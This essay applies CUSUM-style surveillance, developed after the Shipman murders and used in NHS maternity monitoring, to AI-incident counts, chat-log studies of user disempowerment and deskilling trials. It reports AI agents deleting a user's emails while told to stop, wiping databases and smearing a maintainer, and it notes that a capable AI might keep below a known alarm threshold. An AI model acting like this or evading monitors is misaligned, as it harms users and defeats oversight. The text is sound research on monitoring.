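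By the end of 1984, 105 of Shipman's patients had died, compared with 59.2 expected, and the score had reached 13.6. A threshold of 13.1 keeps the chance of even one false alarm among 25,000 doctors at about 5%, so the score would have triggered an alarm that year. The score for female patients alone would have crossed even the one-in-a-million threshold in 1985. A prosecution in 1984 could have saved about 175 lives, but by then Shipman's patients had already suffered 46 more deaths than expected.

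The date is less certain than this calculation suggests. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that the alarm could have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors used for comparison. Similarly, the test could have raised an alarm about children's heart surgery in Bristol only after a national register published the 1991 results. Spiegelhalter and Best say Shipman was detectable at the end of 1985, weeks before Macey's death, but "only theoretically", because nobody had data on death rates among GPs' patients at the time.

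### A thousand doctors at once

The Inquiry wanted to know whether such monitoring could work for GPs in general. Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003), in *Following Shipman*, drew CUSUM charts for 1,009 GPs in five English health authorities, using annual deaths from 1993 to 1999. Even after they adjusted for age, death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors. They had little information on how ill the patients were, so they treated the unexplained variation as extra noise, which statisticians call allowing for *overdispersion*.

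The correction avoids many false alarms, but it also makes murder harder to detect. *Could maths have caught Shipman?*, an article in the mathematics magazine Plus, puts Shipman's excess of about ten deaths a year in the early 1990s at 1.7 on the study's scale and his excess of nearly 40 in 1998 at 6.6. One unit on that scale, a standard deviation, was therefore about six deaths a year. A doctor who killed six patients a year would have been hard to tell from one whose patients were a little sicker than average.

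With a threshold designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations, 33 doctors triggered an alarm, including Shipman. Aylin and colleagues estimated a 97% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate. A stricter threshold, designed to detect a rise of four standard deviations, flagged Shipman and 11 others. Shipman was not the most extreme of them, although he murdered at least 142 people in those years. Evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, which examined the murders of babies at a Chester hospital, put his alarm about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about him. That is useful warning, but far less than an alarm in 1984 would have given.

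Five of the other 11 doctors worked in West Sussex. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) confirmed that their patients' death rates were high, at 45% to 139% above the county average after adjustment for age and sex. More than a third of the deaths happened in nursing homes, and the doctors with the largest share of such deaths also had the highest death rates. Two experienced GPs read the notes of 153 patients and found no evidence of poor care, but 39 patients' notes had too little detail for either reviewer to say whether they would have signed the death certificate.

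Billett and colleagues concluded that the doctors' death rates were high because they looked after many nursing-home residents. This is probably right, and investigations of the other flagged doctors reached the same conclusion. But Billett and colleagues admit that care in nursing homes can be poor, so an explanation that clears the doctors can leave harm from poor care unexamined. The work was also slow and expensive, even though it covered only one year of each doctor's practice.

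A higher threshold makes chance alarms rarer, but it only delays alarms about doctors like these, whose high death rates were real and lasting. Preventing those alarms requires better risk adjustment, which here meant recording which patients lived in nursing homes. Similarly, if an AI indicator rises because a firm has sensibly automated its printer-paper orders, a higher threshold only delays the alarm.

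### What it costs to run many charts

An organisation that watches many series will get frequent false alarms by chance alone. If it runs 50 independent charts, each with a mean time to false alarm of ten years (520 weeks), it will get a false alarm about every ten weeks on average. If one rise in demand affects many charts at once, the false alarms will tend to cluster, but their average number per year stays the same.

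The simplest remedy is a higher threshold. To have only one false alarm in ten years across all 50 charts, each chart needs a mean time to false alarm of 500 years. The formulas from the weekly-orders example give the added delay:

| Change to detect | Delay with one chart | Delay with 50 charts |
|---|---|---|
| Step of 1 unit | 9 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Step of 0.1 units | 170 weeks | about 780 weeks |
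| Ramp of 0.01 units a week, fixed baseline | 72 weeks | 85 weeks |

Detecting a large step takes eight weeks longer, which most organisations could accept. For a small step that never grows, the delay rises from about three years to fifteen, which makes the chart useless for that case. Detecting the ramp takes only about three months longer, because the evidence builds up faster every week.

The other main remedy is to accept some false alarms but limit their share of all alarms, which is called the *false discovery rate*. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) discusses this rate in connection with England's health regulator, which had to watch more than 200,000 indicators for excess deaths. If each indicator gave a false alarm once every ten years on average, staff would face about 55 false alarms a day. In a smaller example,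 the paper compares changes in infection rates at 168 hospital trusts. Sixteen trusts fell outside the usual 95% limits, but chance alone would put about eight there, so perhaps half of the sixteen were due to chance.

The usual method of controlling false discoveries ranks the charts from most to least suspicious. With 50 charts and a target of 10% false discoveries, a chart that signals alone needs a result that chance would produce no more than 0.2% of the time. If ten charts signal together, the limit for each rises to 2%. A single drifting indicator is therefore detected about as late as it would be under a strict threshold. Detection is faster when several indicators drift together, as Kulveit and colleagues expect in gradual disempowerment. The method was designed for a single look at the data, so anyone who applies it every week must also allow for the repeated looks.

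### From family doctors to maternity wards

In December 2004 the Shipman Inquiry recommended a national system for monitoring GPs' death rates. But that year patients began to register with whole practices instead of individual doctors, and one doctor's murders are harder to see among the deaths of several colleagues' patients. After seven years of monitoring, charts for individual doctors would have an 82% to 97% chance of catching a GP who killed ten patients a year, depending on the threshold. Charts for whole practices would have a 41% to 75% chance. Such monitoring might eventually catch another Shipman, but only after dozens of deaths. Closer scrutiny of each death certificate could catch a murderer sooner.

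The method has worked better in hospitals, where records contain more detail about each patient. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied the risk-adjusted test to 23,020 heart-bypass admissions in Massachusetts. The test raised six alarms in 83 hospital-years, while the state's public reports had identified five cases of unusually high mortality. Children's heart surgery and paediatric intensive care in England already use CUSUM.

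The largest descendant of the Shipman method is the Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS), which went into use across England in late 2025 (NHS England, *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns*, 2025). Spiegelhalter helped lead its development. MOSS counts stillbirths and newborn deaths among babies carried to term, because poor care during labour causes a larger share of these deaths than of deaths among premature babies. It calculates each maternity unit's expected number of deaths from the unit's births and the national death rate. The formula in NHS England's *Annex 4* adds one for each death and subtracts 1.44 times the expected number, which is the Shipman score in different units.

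The amber and red thresholds in MOSS correspond to average run lengths of 20 and 100. Since MOSS works from monthly expected rates, a unit where nothing has changed should give an amber signal about every 20 months and a red one about every eight years. NHS England describes an amber signal as giving 95% confidence that the rise is real, and a red one 99%, which is misleading because the chance that a signal is real also depends on how often units actually deteriorate. MNSI, England's maternity safety investigation body, refers to recent inspections of 131 units. If each had a chart, MOSS would produce six or seven false amber signals a month and one or two false red ones.

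NHS England also reports that MOSS would have given signals at four places that later had serious incidents, including East Kent and Nottingham. This is weak evidence on its own, because about 95% of units with an unchanged death rate would give at least one amber signal within five years. It would be more useful to know how early the red signals came and how many safe units gave red signals over the same period.

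Accepting frequent false alarms may still be reasonable here. After a signal, the unit's own leaders must complete a safety check within eight working days, which is a far smaller burden than investigating a doctor for murder. NHS England's *Annex 5* compares MOSS to a smoke alarm. MOSS also does not adjust for deprivation or ethnicity, because doing so could hide poor care in the places where babies are most at risk.

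### What AI monitoring lacks

A death is a clear event, and an official outside the surgery records it. Shipman could lie about why a patient had died, but the patient still appeared in the count. For most AI indicators, somebody first has to decide what counts as an event. If an agent places an order under a general permission that a manager granted last year, one firm may record the order as approved and another as unapproved. The firm that keeps the log may also sell the agent, and it can change the definition of approval without anyone outside noticing. A rule that only counts reported incidents will respond to changes in reporting as well as changes in behaviour.

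The test could also compare Shipman's death rates with those of thousands of other doctors. Their records showed how many deaths to expect in a bad winter, so the test didn't need to assume that normal death rates stay constant. Comparison with peers works when one doctor goes wrong and the rest do not. If death rates rose slowly in every maternity unit in England, the rolling three-year national average that MOSS uses would rise too, and few units would stand out. AI could easily produce this kind of shared change, because many offices use the same few models and may relax their checks in the same year. An organisation could keep some teams working without AI as a comparison group, but it would have to start before everyone relied on AI, and keep paying for the slower work. Nobody was monitoring Shipman's death rates, so he had no alarm to evade, but a capable AI system might know the alarm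 threshold and stay below it.

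## Counting incidents that AI users report: the Loss of Control Observatory

No official register records when AI systems disobey their users. The closest substitute is a count of the cases that users choose to post online. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British research organisation, keeps one at its Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The methods that might have exposed Shipman suit this count, because incidents, like deaths, arrive day by day, and the count comes from outside the companies that sell the AI. Reported incidents rose almost fivefold in five months over the winter of 2025–26, but reports can increase without any increase in misbehaviour.

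### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for real cases of *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the user or developer intends. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, in which an AI system is disobedient or secretive but not necessarily both. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, they collected 3,391,950 posts from X (formerly Twitter). Each post mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misconduct or alarm, such as "exfiltrate" or "omg", and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They wanted this attachment because a transcript, unlike a complaint alone, shows what the AI did.

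A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, discarded the posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of its evidence. A post scores 3 if the behaviour could just as easily be an ordinary mistake. It scores 5 if the evidence is clear and a mundane explanation is less likely, but the transcript is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is a little doubtful. It scores 7 if the evidence should convince a sceptical safety researcher. The model was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt, and to penalise jokes, advertisements and cases where the user tricked the AI into misbehaving.

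Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and many described the same events. To count each event once, the researchers grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product doing the same kind of thing within 60 days. They also reviewed every group of three or more posts individually. This reduced the 895 posts to 698 incidents. One event accounted for 112 of the posts, in which an agent called OpenClaw removed hundreds of emails from a user's inbox while the user repeatedly told it to stop.

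Most of the incidents were minor. None scored 9 and only one scored 8. In that case, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent responded by publishing a blog post accusing the volunteer of prejudice.

To choose the scoring model, the researchers compared nine language models' scores on 52 posts with the consensus of two experts. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.77. The two experts agreed with each other less, at 0.70, but this doesn't show that the model is a better judge than an expert, because averaging two people's scores removes some of their individual errors and makes the average easier to agree with than either person. The model's 0.77 is also slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same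 52 posts to pick the best model.

A sample of 52 is too small to show how often the model passes unsuitable posts. Fewer than one in 200 screened posts scored 5 or more, so if the model wrongly passed one unsuitable post in 400, those mistakes would make up half of the 895. The total of 698 is therefore uncertain. However, mistakes at a constant rate would grow only as fast as the number of screened posts and could not produce a fivefold rise.

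Removing duplicates has faults too. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list five posts about Replit, a coding tool, that their software had merged and that they split into five incidents. By their own descriptions, two of the posts are about the deletion of the same company's database, two are about the same wiped codebase, and the fifth rounds up several agents' mistakes. The database deletion also appears to be a case that made the news in July 2025, three months before the collection began. A few such errors hardly change a total of 698, but they show that a post can be dated months after the event.

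### A fivefold rise, measured afterwards

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days, about two a day, and 319 in the last 32 days, about ten a day, an increase by a factor of 4.9. Discussion of misbehaving AI also increased over the same period, but much less. The number of screened posts grew by a factor of 1.7, and the number of posts combining AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3.

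Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the two months using a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all 64 daily counts and checks whether the later days rank higher, and Welch's t-test, which compares the two averages. Under either test, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred billion times. They also fitted a curve of steady percentage growth to all 152 days and estimated a rate of about 47% a month, or roughly 27% after adjusting for the two kinds of post.

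The plain version of that model assumes that incidents occur independently, so that the variance of the daily counts equals their mean. The actual variance around the curve was 1.8 times as large. Under the plain model, the probability of an adjusted trend this strong arising by chance was less than one in a billion. When the researchers allowed for the extra scatter, it rose to six in a thousand. The evidence for growth is still good, but far weaker than the headline tests suggest.

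These tests don't work as an alarm because they compare the first and last months of a finished record. By the time the researchers could run them, the daily rate had already reached ten. Someone watching in December would not have had the final month's data, and would have had to decide each day whether the latest counts justified a warning. Repeating the two-month comparison daily would bring back the problem of repeated looks.

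### A daily alarm on the same count

Suppose that CLTR had taken two incidents a day as normal, on the evidence of the first month, and had begun a CUSUM on 13 November, tuned to detect a rise to three a day. Incidents, like deaths, roughly follow a Poisson distribution, so the score resembles the one for Shipman, with Page's reset added:

W(today) = max(0, W(yesterday) + x log 1.5 − 1)

Here x is the day's count. Each incident adds 0.41 to the total and each day subtracts 1, so the total tends to fall when incidents average two a day and to rise when they average three. With a threshold of log 365, or 5.9, the mean time to a false alarm is at least a year. That bound is cautious, since the approximation used for the weekly orders gives a mean of about five years.

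Dividing the threshold by the average daily gain gives a first estimate of the delay. At a true rate of three a day, the total gains 0.22 points a day, so the alarm takes about 27 days. At four a day it takes about 10 days, and at ten a day about two days.

The real rate rose gradually instead of jumping. If it had grown smoothly at 47% a month, the alarm would have sounded around 19 December, at a rate of about 3.5 incidents a day. That is nearly three months before the collection ended, so the method is fast enough for a change of this size. However, nobody could have run this exact alarm at the time, because Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't released until February 2026.

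A single month is also a short baseline, and with 65 incidents and the extra scatter, the true starting rate could have been between about 1.4 and 2.7 a day. If it was 2.5 a day, the total would no longer tend to fall, and a false alarm would come about every three months. CLTR could have waited for a longer baseline, but the rate was already rising.

Clustering also causes false alarms. Suppose incidents come in pairs, because each case that attracts attention prompts another user to post a similar one. The average is still two a day, but the variance is twice the mean, close to the ratio of 1.8 that Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured. The guaranteed mean time to false alarm then falls from 365 days to 19, its square root, and the approximate mean falls from five years to about five months. Doubling the threshold restores the guarantee but doubles every delay, so detecting a rise to three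 a day takes almost eight weeks.

Merging duplicates cannot solve this, because a copycat post may describe a separate, genuine incident. But it does prevent the worse error of counting every post about one incident as a new incident. The 112 posts about the deleted emails appeared over 17 days, or more than six a day. If CLTR had counted them separately, the alarm would have sounded on about the third day, even if AI systems were behaving no worse than before.

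Counting only incidents that score 7 or more would give cleaner data, since according to the scoring prompt these scores should reliably show trends. There were 30 such incidents in five months, or one every five days. With a tenth as many events, the same alarm would need about nine months instead of four weeks to detect a 50% rise.

### A new record that matched the old one

In late August 2026, CLTR shared new figures with The Guardian. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents for July, almost double the June figure. The exact numbers are 306 for July and 158 for June, according to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), an article on CLTR's own release by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by 9 August.

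The doubling is too large to be chance. But 306 incidents in 31 days is 9.9 a day, almost exactly the rate in the first study's final month. The highest rate was in the 30 days to 7 August, with 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day. The earlier peak, in March, was 10.5 a day, or about 315 incidents if it also covered 30 days. Two months with the same true rate would often differ by 23 incidents, so the new record could be chance.

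The series rose fivefold by March, fell by about half by June, and then doubled in July. Steady growth of 47% a month would have brought it to nearly 60 incidents a day by July. An alarm designed to detect a rise that never reverses would have sounded in December and provided no useful information after that. To detect the July rise, CLTR would have had to reset the baseline after the spring. With June's 5.3 incidents a day as the baseline, a CUSUM tuned to detect a 50% increase would take about four days to detect July's rate.

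Publicity could explain some of the July rise. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, discusses several cases that surfaced in the weeks before 6 August, in which AI models broke through their boundaries and acted against real systems. It places three of them at level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk. Users who had read about such cases may have been quicker to recognise and post their own. Dividing the number of July incidents by the number of posts screened that month, as the first study did for its own months, would partly check this.

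Counts based on news reports offer little help in deciding. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July, while the Observatory found 464 in June and July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had already found that the database contained only a small fraction of their cases, since journalists seldom cover incidents such as a deleted folder. News-based records can also count a report about incidents as another incident. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026), an entry in an incident monitor with AI-generated text, classes the news of the Observatory's July total as an AI incident.

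### More misbehaviour, or more agents and more posts?

The count is the product of how much people use AI agents, how often the agents misbehave per hour of use, how often users notice and post about it, and how often the pipeline recognises those posts. If agent use had tripled over the winter and users had become 1.6 times as likely to post, the count would have risen to 4.8 times its earlier level with no change in the agents' behaviour.

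Agent use could plausibly have tripled. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new models for agent work before the collection ended. The comparison with screened posts does not rule out this explanation, because it adjusts for how much people talk about AI misconduct, not for how much work they give to agents. It may also adjust too much, since worse behaviour would itself make people talk more about misconduct.

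The kind of evidence users post may also have changed. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases while using AI at work. A coding agent logs every command, so its user can post a screenshot that proves what happened, while someone misled by a chatbot in conversation has less evidence to post. As people moved from chatbots to agents, a larger share of complaints would have come with evidence good enough to score 5, which would help explain why the share of screened posts that became incidents rose from 0.2% to 0.6%.

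Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept most of this. They say the rise could be explained by more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in reporting, or a change in models' tendency to misbehave. Their method cannot measure that tendency, they say, without knowing how many interactions went well. They also think the true number is almost certainly higher than their count, because many users don't report incidents and company developers often cannot share transcripts. Under-reporting makes the total too low, but it affects the trend only if the share of incidents reported changes over time.

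The Observatory's researchers defend the count as one source among several, useful for spotting trends and spikes that deserve investigation. They compare it to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Regulators cannot rely on every report, but the reports together are still valuable. This is a fair defence of collecting the data, but a medicines regulator can also find out roughly how many people took a drug, and nobody publishes the equivalent figure for AI agents.

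The total is informative even without that figure. If agents delete more databases only because people use them more, more people still lose their data. The Observatory also reports that a growing share of incidents are severe, though most have caused no significant harm. More use alone would not raise that share, so its growth is better evidence of worsening behaviour than growth in the total. But the share could also rise if people gave agents riskier work or if the scoring changed.

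### When the classifier changes

Of the 698 incidents in the first study, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts. A model that scored every post one point lower would have found only 182. If a more lenient model replaced the current one and passed 50% more posts, the count would jump from two incidents a day to three, and the CUSUM would raise an alarm in about four weeks even though the agents had not changed.

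This does not explain the 4.9-fold rise, because the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to score the whole period. But it matters for a monitor that has to run for years, since AI companies withdraw old models and the people running the monitor will want to use better ones. Researchers at MIT also use language models to classify incidents, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that they had enough doubt about consistency to test eight models against expert reviewers.

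The search terms can cause the same problem. They include OpenClaw and several related names, although OpenClaw launched a month after the collection period began. If CLTR never updates the list, it may miss incidents involving new products, but an update may make the count jump that day.

The simplest precaution is to keep a large, fixed set of old posts and have every new model score them before it replaces the current one. The old and new models can then run side by side for a month, and the difference between their counts shows how far to move the baseline. This catches changes made by the monitor's staff, but not gradual changes in the posts, such as a new style of screenshot that the model reads badly.

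Regular human checks can catch both. Csillag and colleagues' method corrects a model's errors using a human-checked sample, dividing each correction by the chance that the case was selected. If people check one post in ten, each correction counts ten times, so on average the model's errors cancel. Csillag and colleagues also prove that the analyst can switch models partway through without losing the false-alarm guarantee, as long as the choice uses only past data.

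Incidents are so rare that a random check of one screened post in a hundred would have included only about nine of the 895 that scored 5 or more. The checkers should therefore review a much larger share of the posts that score near the cut-off, which the method allows. The checkers' own standard also has to stay constant, so some of the posts they review should be old ones with known scores.

### What a rate per hour would settle

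Suppose, using invented figures, that agents worked ten million hours in the first month of the study and 49 million in the last. Then the rate of reported incidents per hour did not change, and the rise came entirely from greater use. If they instead worked 20 million hours in the last month, the rate rose about two and a half times, and greater use explains only part of the rise. AI companies could calculate the real hours from their own records.

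With such figures, the alarm would need only a small change. The expected count, E, would be the day's hours of agent use multiplied by the normal number of incidents per hour, and the daily score would be x log 1.5 − E/2. When E is 2, this equals the earlier score. If agent use doubled, four incidents a day would become normal, and the total would keep falling back to zero. Shipman's score used expected deaths in the same way.

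Dividing incidents by hours of use would correct for growth in use, but the rate would still rise if users became more willing to post about incidents. An hour of agent work may also contain far more actions than it did a year earlier, or riskier ones, so a rate per thousand commands might be fairer. To remove the effect of posting, companies would have to examine a random sample of sessions, whether or not anyone had complained. The Observatory's researchers want governments to require AI companies to monitor and report serious incidents. Those reports would be much easier to interpret if companies also had to publish the hours of use and the number of sessions examined.

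Even a complete record of incidents would miss changes that users have come to accept. The first time an agent publishes code without asking, its user may post an angry screenshot. A year later the same user may have given it standing permission, so the same action would no longer count as an incident, and the total would fall even though the agent had become more autonomous.

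## Dependence on AI: what chat records show and what happens when the AI is withdrawn

People who depend on an AI have little reason to complain about it, so a count of reported incidents can miss dependence altogether. Records of ordinary conversations also include satisfied users. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, is the first large study of such records. It analysed conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant.

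### Rating 1.5 million conversations

The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife when they would not otherwise do so, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their view.

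A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values. The researchers therefore measure *disempowerment potential*, which is the potential for a conversation to lead to one of these distortions, whether or not it did. They rate each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, the rating is mild if Claude lets a small factual error pass, and severe if it confirms a delusion or makes up information. For actions, the rating is severe if the user hands over many decisions in several areas of life.

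The sample was 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation on the three kinds of distortion and on four conditions that might make distortion more likely, including reliance on the AI.

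One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales to check Opus's ratings. Opus matched that person's rating exactly in 74% of the 350 cases and came within one level in 96%. In a separate check, the first filter wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The figures were one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%).

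The severe rates are less certain than the sample size suggests because, as with the Observatory's posts, even a low error rate can account for much of a rare result. Only about 1% of the filtered conversations were rated as having severe potential for distorted beliefs, and a check on 50 conversations cannot show how many of those ratings were mistakes. Agreement to within one level does not rule out such mistakes, because moderate and severe are one level apart.

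The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and, in some cases, had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, the user had done something that did not fit their values, typically sending a message that Claude wrote and later regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, since a user who regrets a message may not come back and tell Claude.

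### Why did the rate rise in 2025?

One week of data cannot show drift, and Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time. It keeps conversations that users rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down for longer, so the researchers used Opus 4.5 to classify 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 for each full month. The same model classified the whole period, so a change of classifier cannot explain the trend.

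Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, increasing sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10% of those rated. Signs of actual harm also rose that summer. By August, users who had adopted false beliefs appeared in about 1% of rated conversations, though the rate later fell partway back.

A change in what people talk about could produce such a rise even if Claude and its users behaved exactly as before. In an invented example, personal topics make up 20% of conversations and 8% of those are worrying, while technical topics make up the other 80% and 1% of those are worrying, so the overall rate is 2.4%. A year later, personal topics make up 30% of conversations and their rate has risen to 10%, while the technical rate is still 1%, so the overall rate is 3.7%.

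This increase of 1.3 percentage points has two parts. If we multiply each topic's change in share by its average rate over the two years and sum the results, we get 0.8 points from the changing mix of topics. If we multiply each topic's change in rate by its average share and sum again, we get 0.5 points from change within topics. A monitor that tracks only the overall rate would show the combined increase, while one that holds the shares at their first-year values would show a rise from 2.4% to 2.8%, caused entirely by the change within personal topics.

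Both kinds of change occurred in the Claude data. The six topics with the highest rates, which include mental health and personal relationships, took up a growing share of rated conversations, while software development's share fell. But rates also rose within the high-risk topics, so the changing mix of topics doesn't fully explain the increase. It could still explain more than the data show, because each topic covers conversations with different levels of risk. "Relationships" includes both choosing a birthday present and deciding whether to leave a violent partner, and a shift from the first to the second would look like a rise in the topic's rate.

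The people who give ratings may also have changed. Few users rate conversations, and those who do probably rate ones that went unusually well or badly. As Claude improved at programming, fewer people would have had reason to complain about broken code, so personal conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated. The ratings did become more favourable, from 76% thumbs up in October 2024 to 84% a year later, which shows that the sample was not stable. But that shift alone could have increased the rate of worrying conversations by at most about a tenth, even if users had given every one of them a thumbs up.

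Another possible cause is the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which came shortly before the sharp increase. But if the new models had behaved worse, the increase should have been sudden, and it took several months. Users may instead have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Signs of vulnerability, such as a bereavement or a mental health crisis, increased more than any of the other three conditions. The researchers doubt that people's lives became that much harder in a year, but they can't tell whether existing users began to disclose more about themselves or whether more vulnerable people began giving ratings.

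More data of the same kind would not settle the question. With 43,000 conversations a month and a rate near 5%, chance moves the monthly figure by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so a CUSUM would detect a one-point rise within the first month. The alarm would show that rated conversations had changed and that topics alone did not explain the change, but it would not establish that Claude had become more harmful or that users in general had become more dependent.

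Separating the causes requires different data. Rating a random sample of all conversations every week would remove the effect of who chooses to give feedback, and Anthropic could keep only the resulting rates. Giving old and new models the same opening messages would show how much the models had changed. Following the same consenting users for years would show whether individuals changed. The study could not show this because it treated every conversation separately.

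User satisfaction would be a poor substitute for any of these. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. That share fell below average when users had acted against their own values, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs. A company that monitored only its ratings might therefore see them improve as users' beliefs became less accurate.

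Chat records are even less informative about lost skills. The study counts the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so losing the ability to navigate by the stars does not count for someone with a GPS. The study rated reliance as severe in about one conversation in 2,500, but this rating depends on what users write, such as "I can't get through my day without you". A programmer who can no longer find a bug unaided may never mention it or even know it, so detecting the loss requires seeing how people work without the AI.

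### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In the best-known test of this kind, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who examine the bowel with a camera. These doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their skill is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In late 2021, four centres introduced an AI system that helps doctors spot growths during the examination. After that, each examination was randomly assigned, according to its date, to be done with or without the AI.

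Zhou (2025) reviews the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI system arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 examinations. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that overreliance on the AI was partly to blame.

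The study did not randomly choose which doctors would be exposed to AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists longer-term trends, different patients and the time of year as possible causes. The data run from September to March, so the study roughly compares autumn with winter. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. It is also unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

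Not all the known differences between the patients help explain the fall in detection. Women made up 62% of the earlier group and 55% of the later one. Since men were more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate should have risen slightly. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. But doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost exactly the same rate in both periods, so any loss of skill may have affected mainly the detection of less dangerous growths.

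*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
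|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, which overlaps with the Polish range. The AI also gave these doctors no measurable benefit while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were using AI on other patients during the same weeks, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A real loss in Poland might therefore have disappeared once the doctors stopped using AI. If so, a hospital should test its doctors while they are using AI, because a test long afterwards could miss the problem.

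Among the inexperienced doctors, the later figure is higher than the first, but by then they had over a year of extra practice, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. AI may even help beginners to learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better independent work from doctors who had trained with AI, although the study included only six doctors.

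### Randomly assigned help

An experiment can avoid the problem of changing patients and seasons by randomly choosing who gets AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave 354 people 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, about half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". They then lost access without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57%, compared with 74% for those who had never had it, and they skipped problems almost twice as often.

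Much of that difference may have come from how people were excluded from the sample. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test without knowing any arithmetic. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of 163 people from the unaided group and only six of 191 from the AI group. In a second experiment with 667 people, the researchers instead based exclusions on a short unaided test that everyone took first. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

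The smaller gap is good evidence of a real effect, but it appeared after about 15 minutes and reflects missed practice or reduced effort that day. We can't multiply it by years of use to predict how much skill people will lose. How people used the AI may also matter. Those who said they mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

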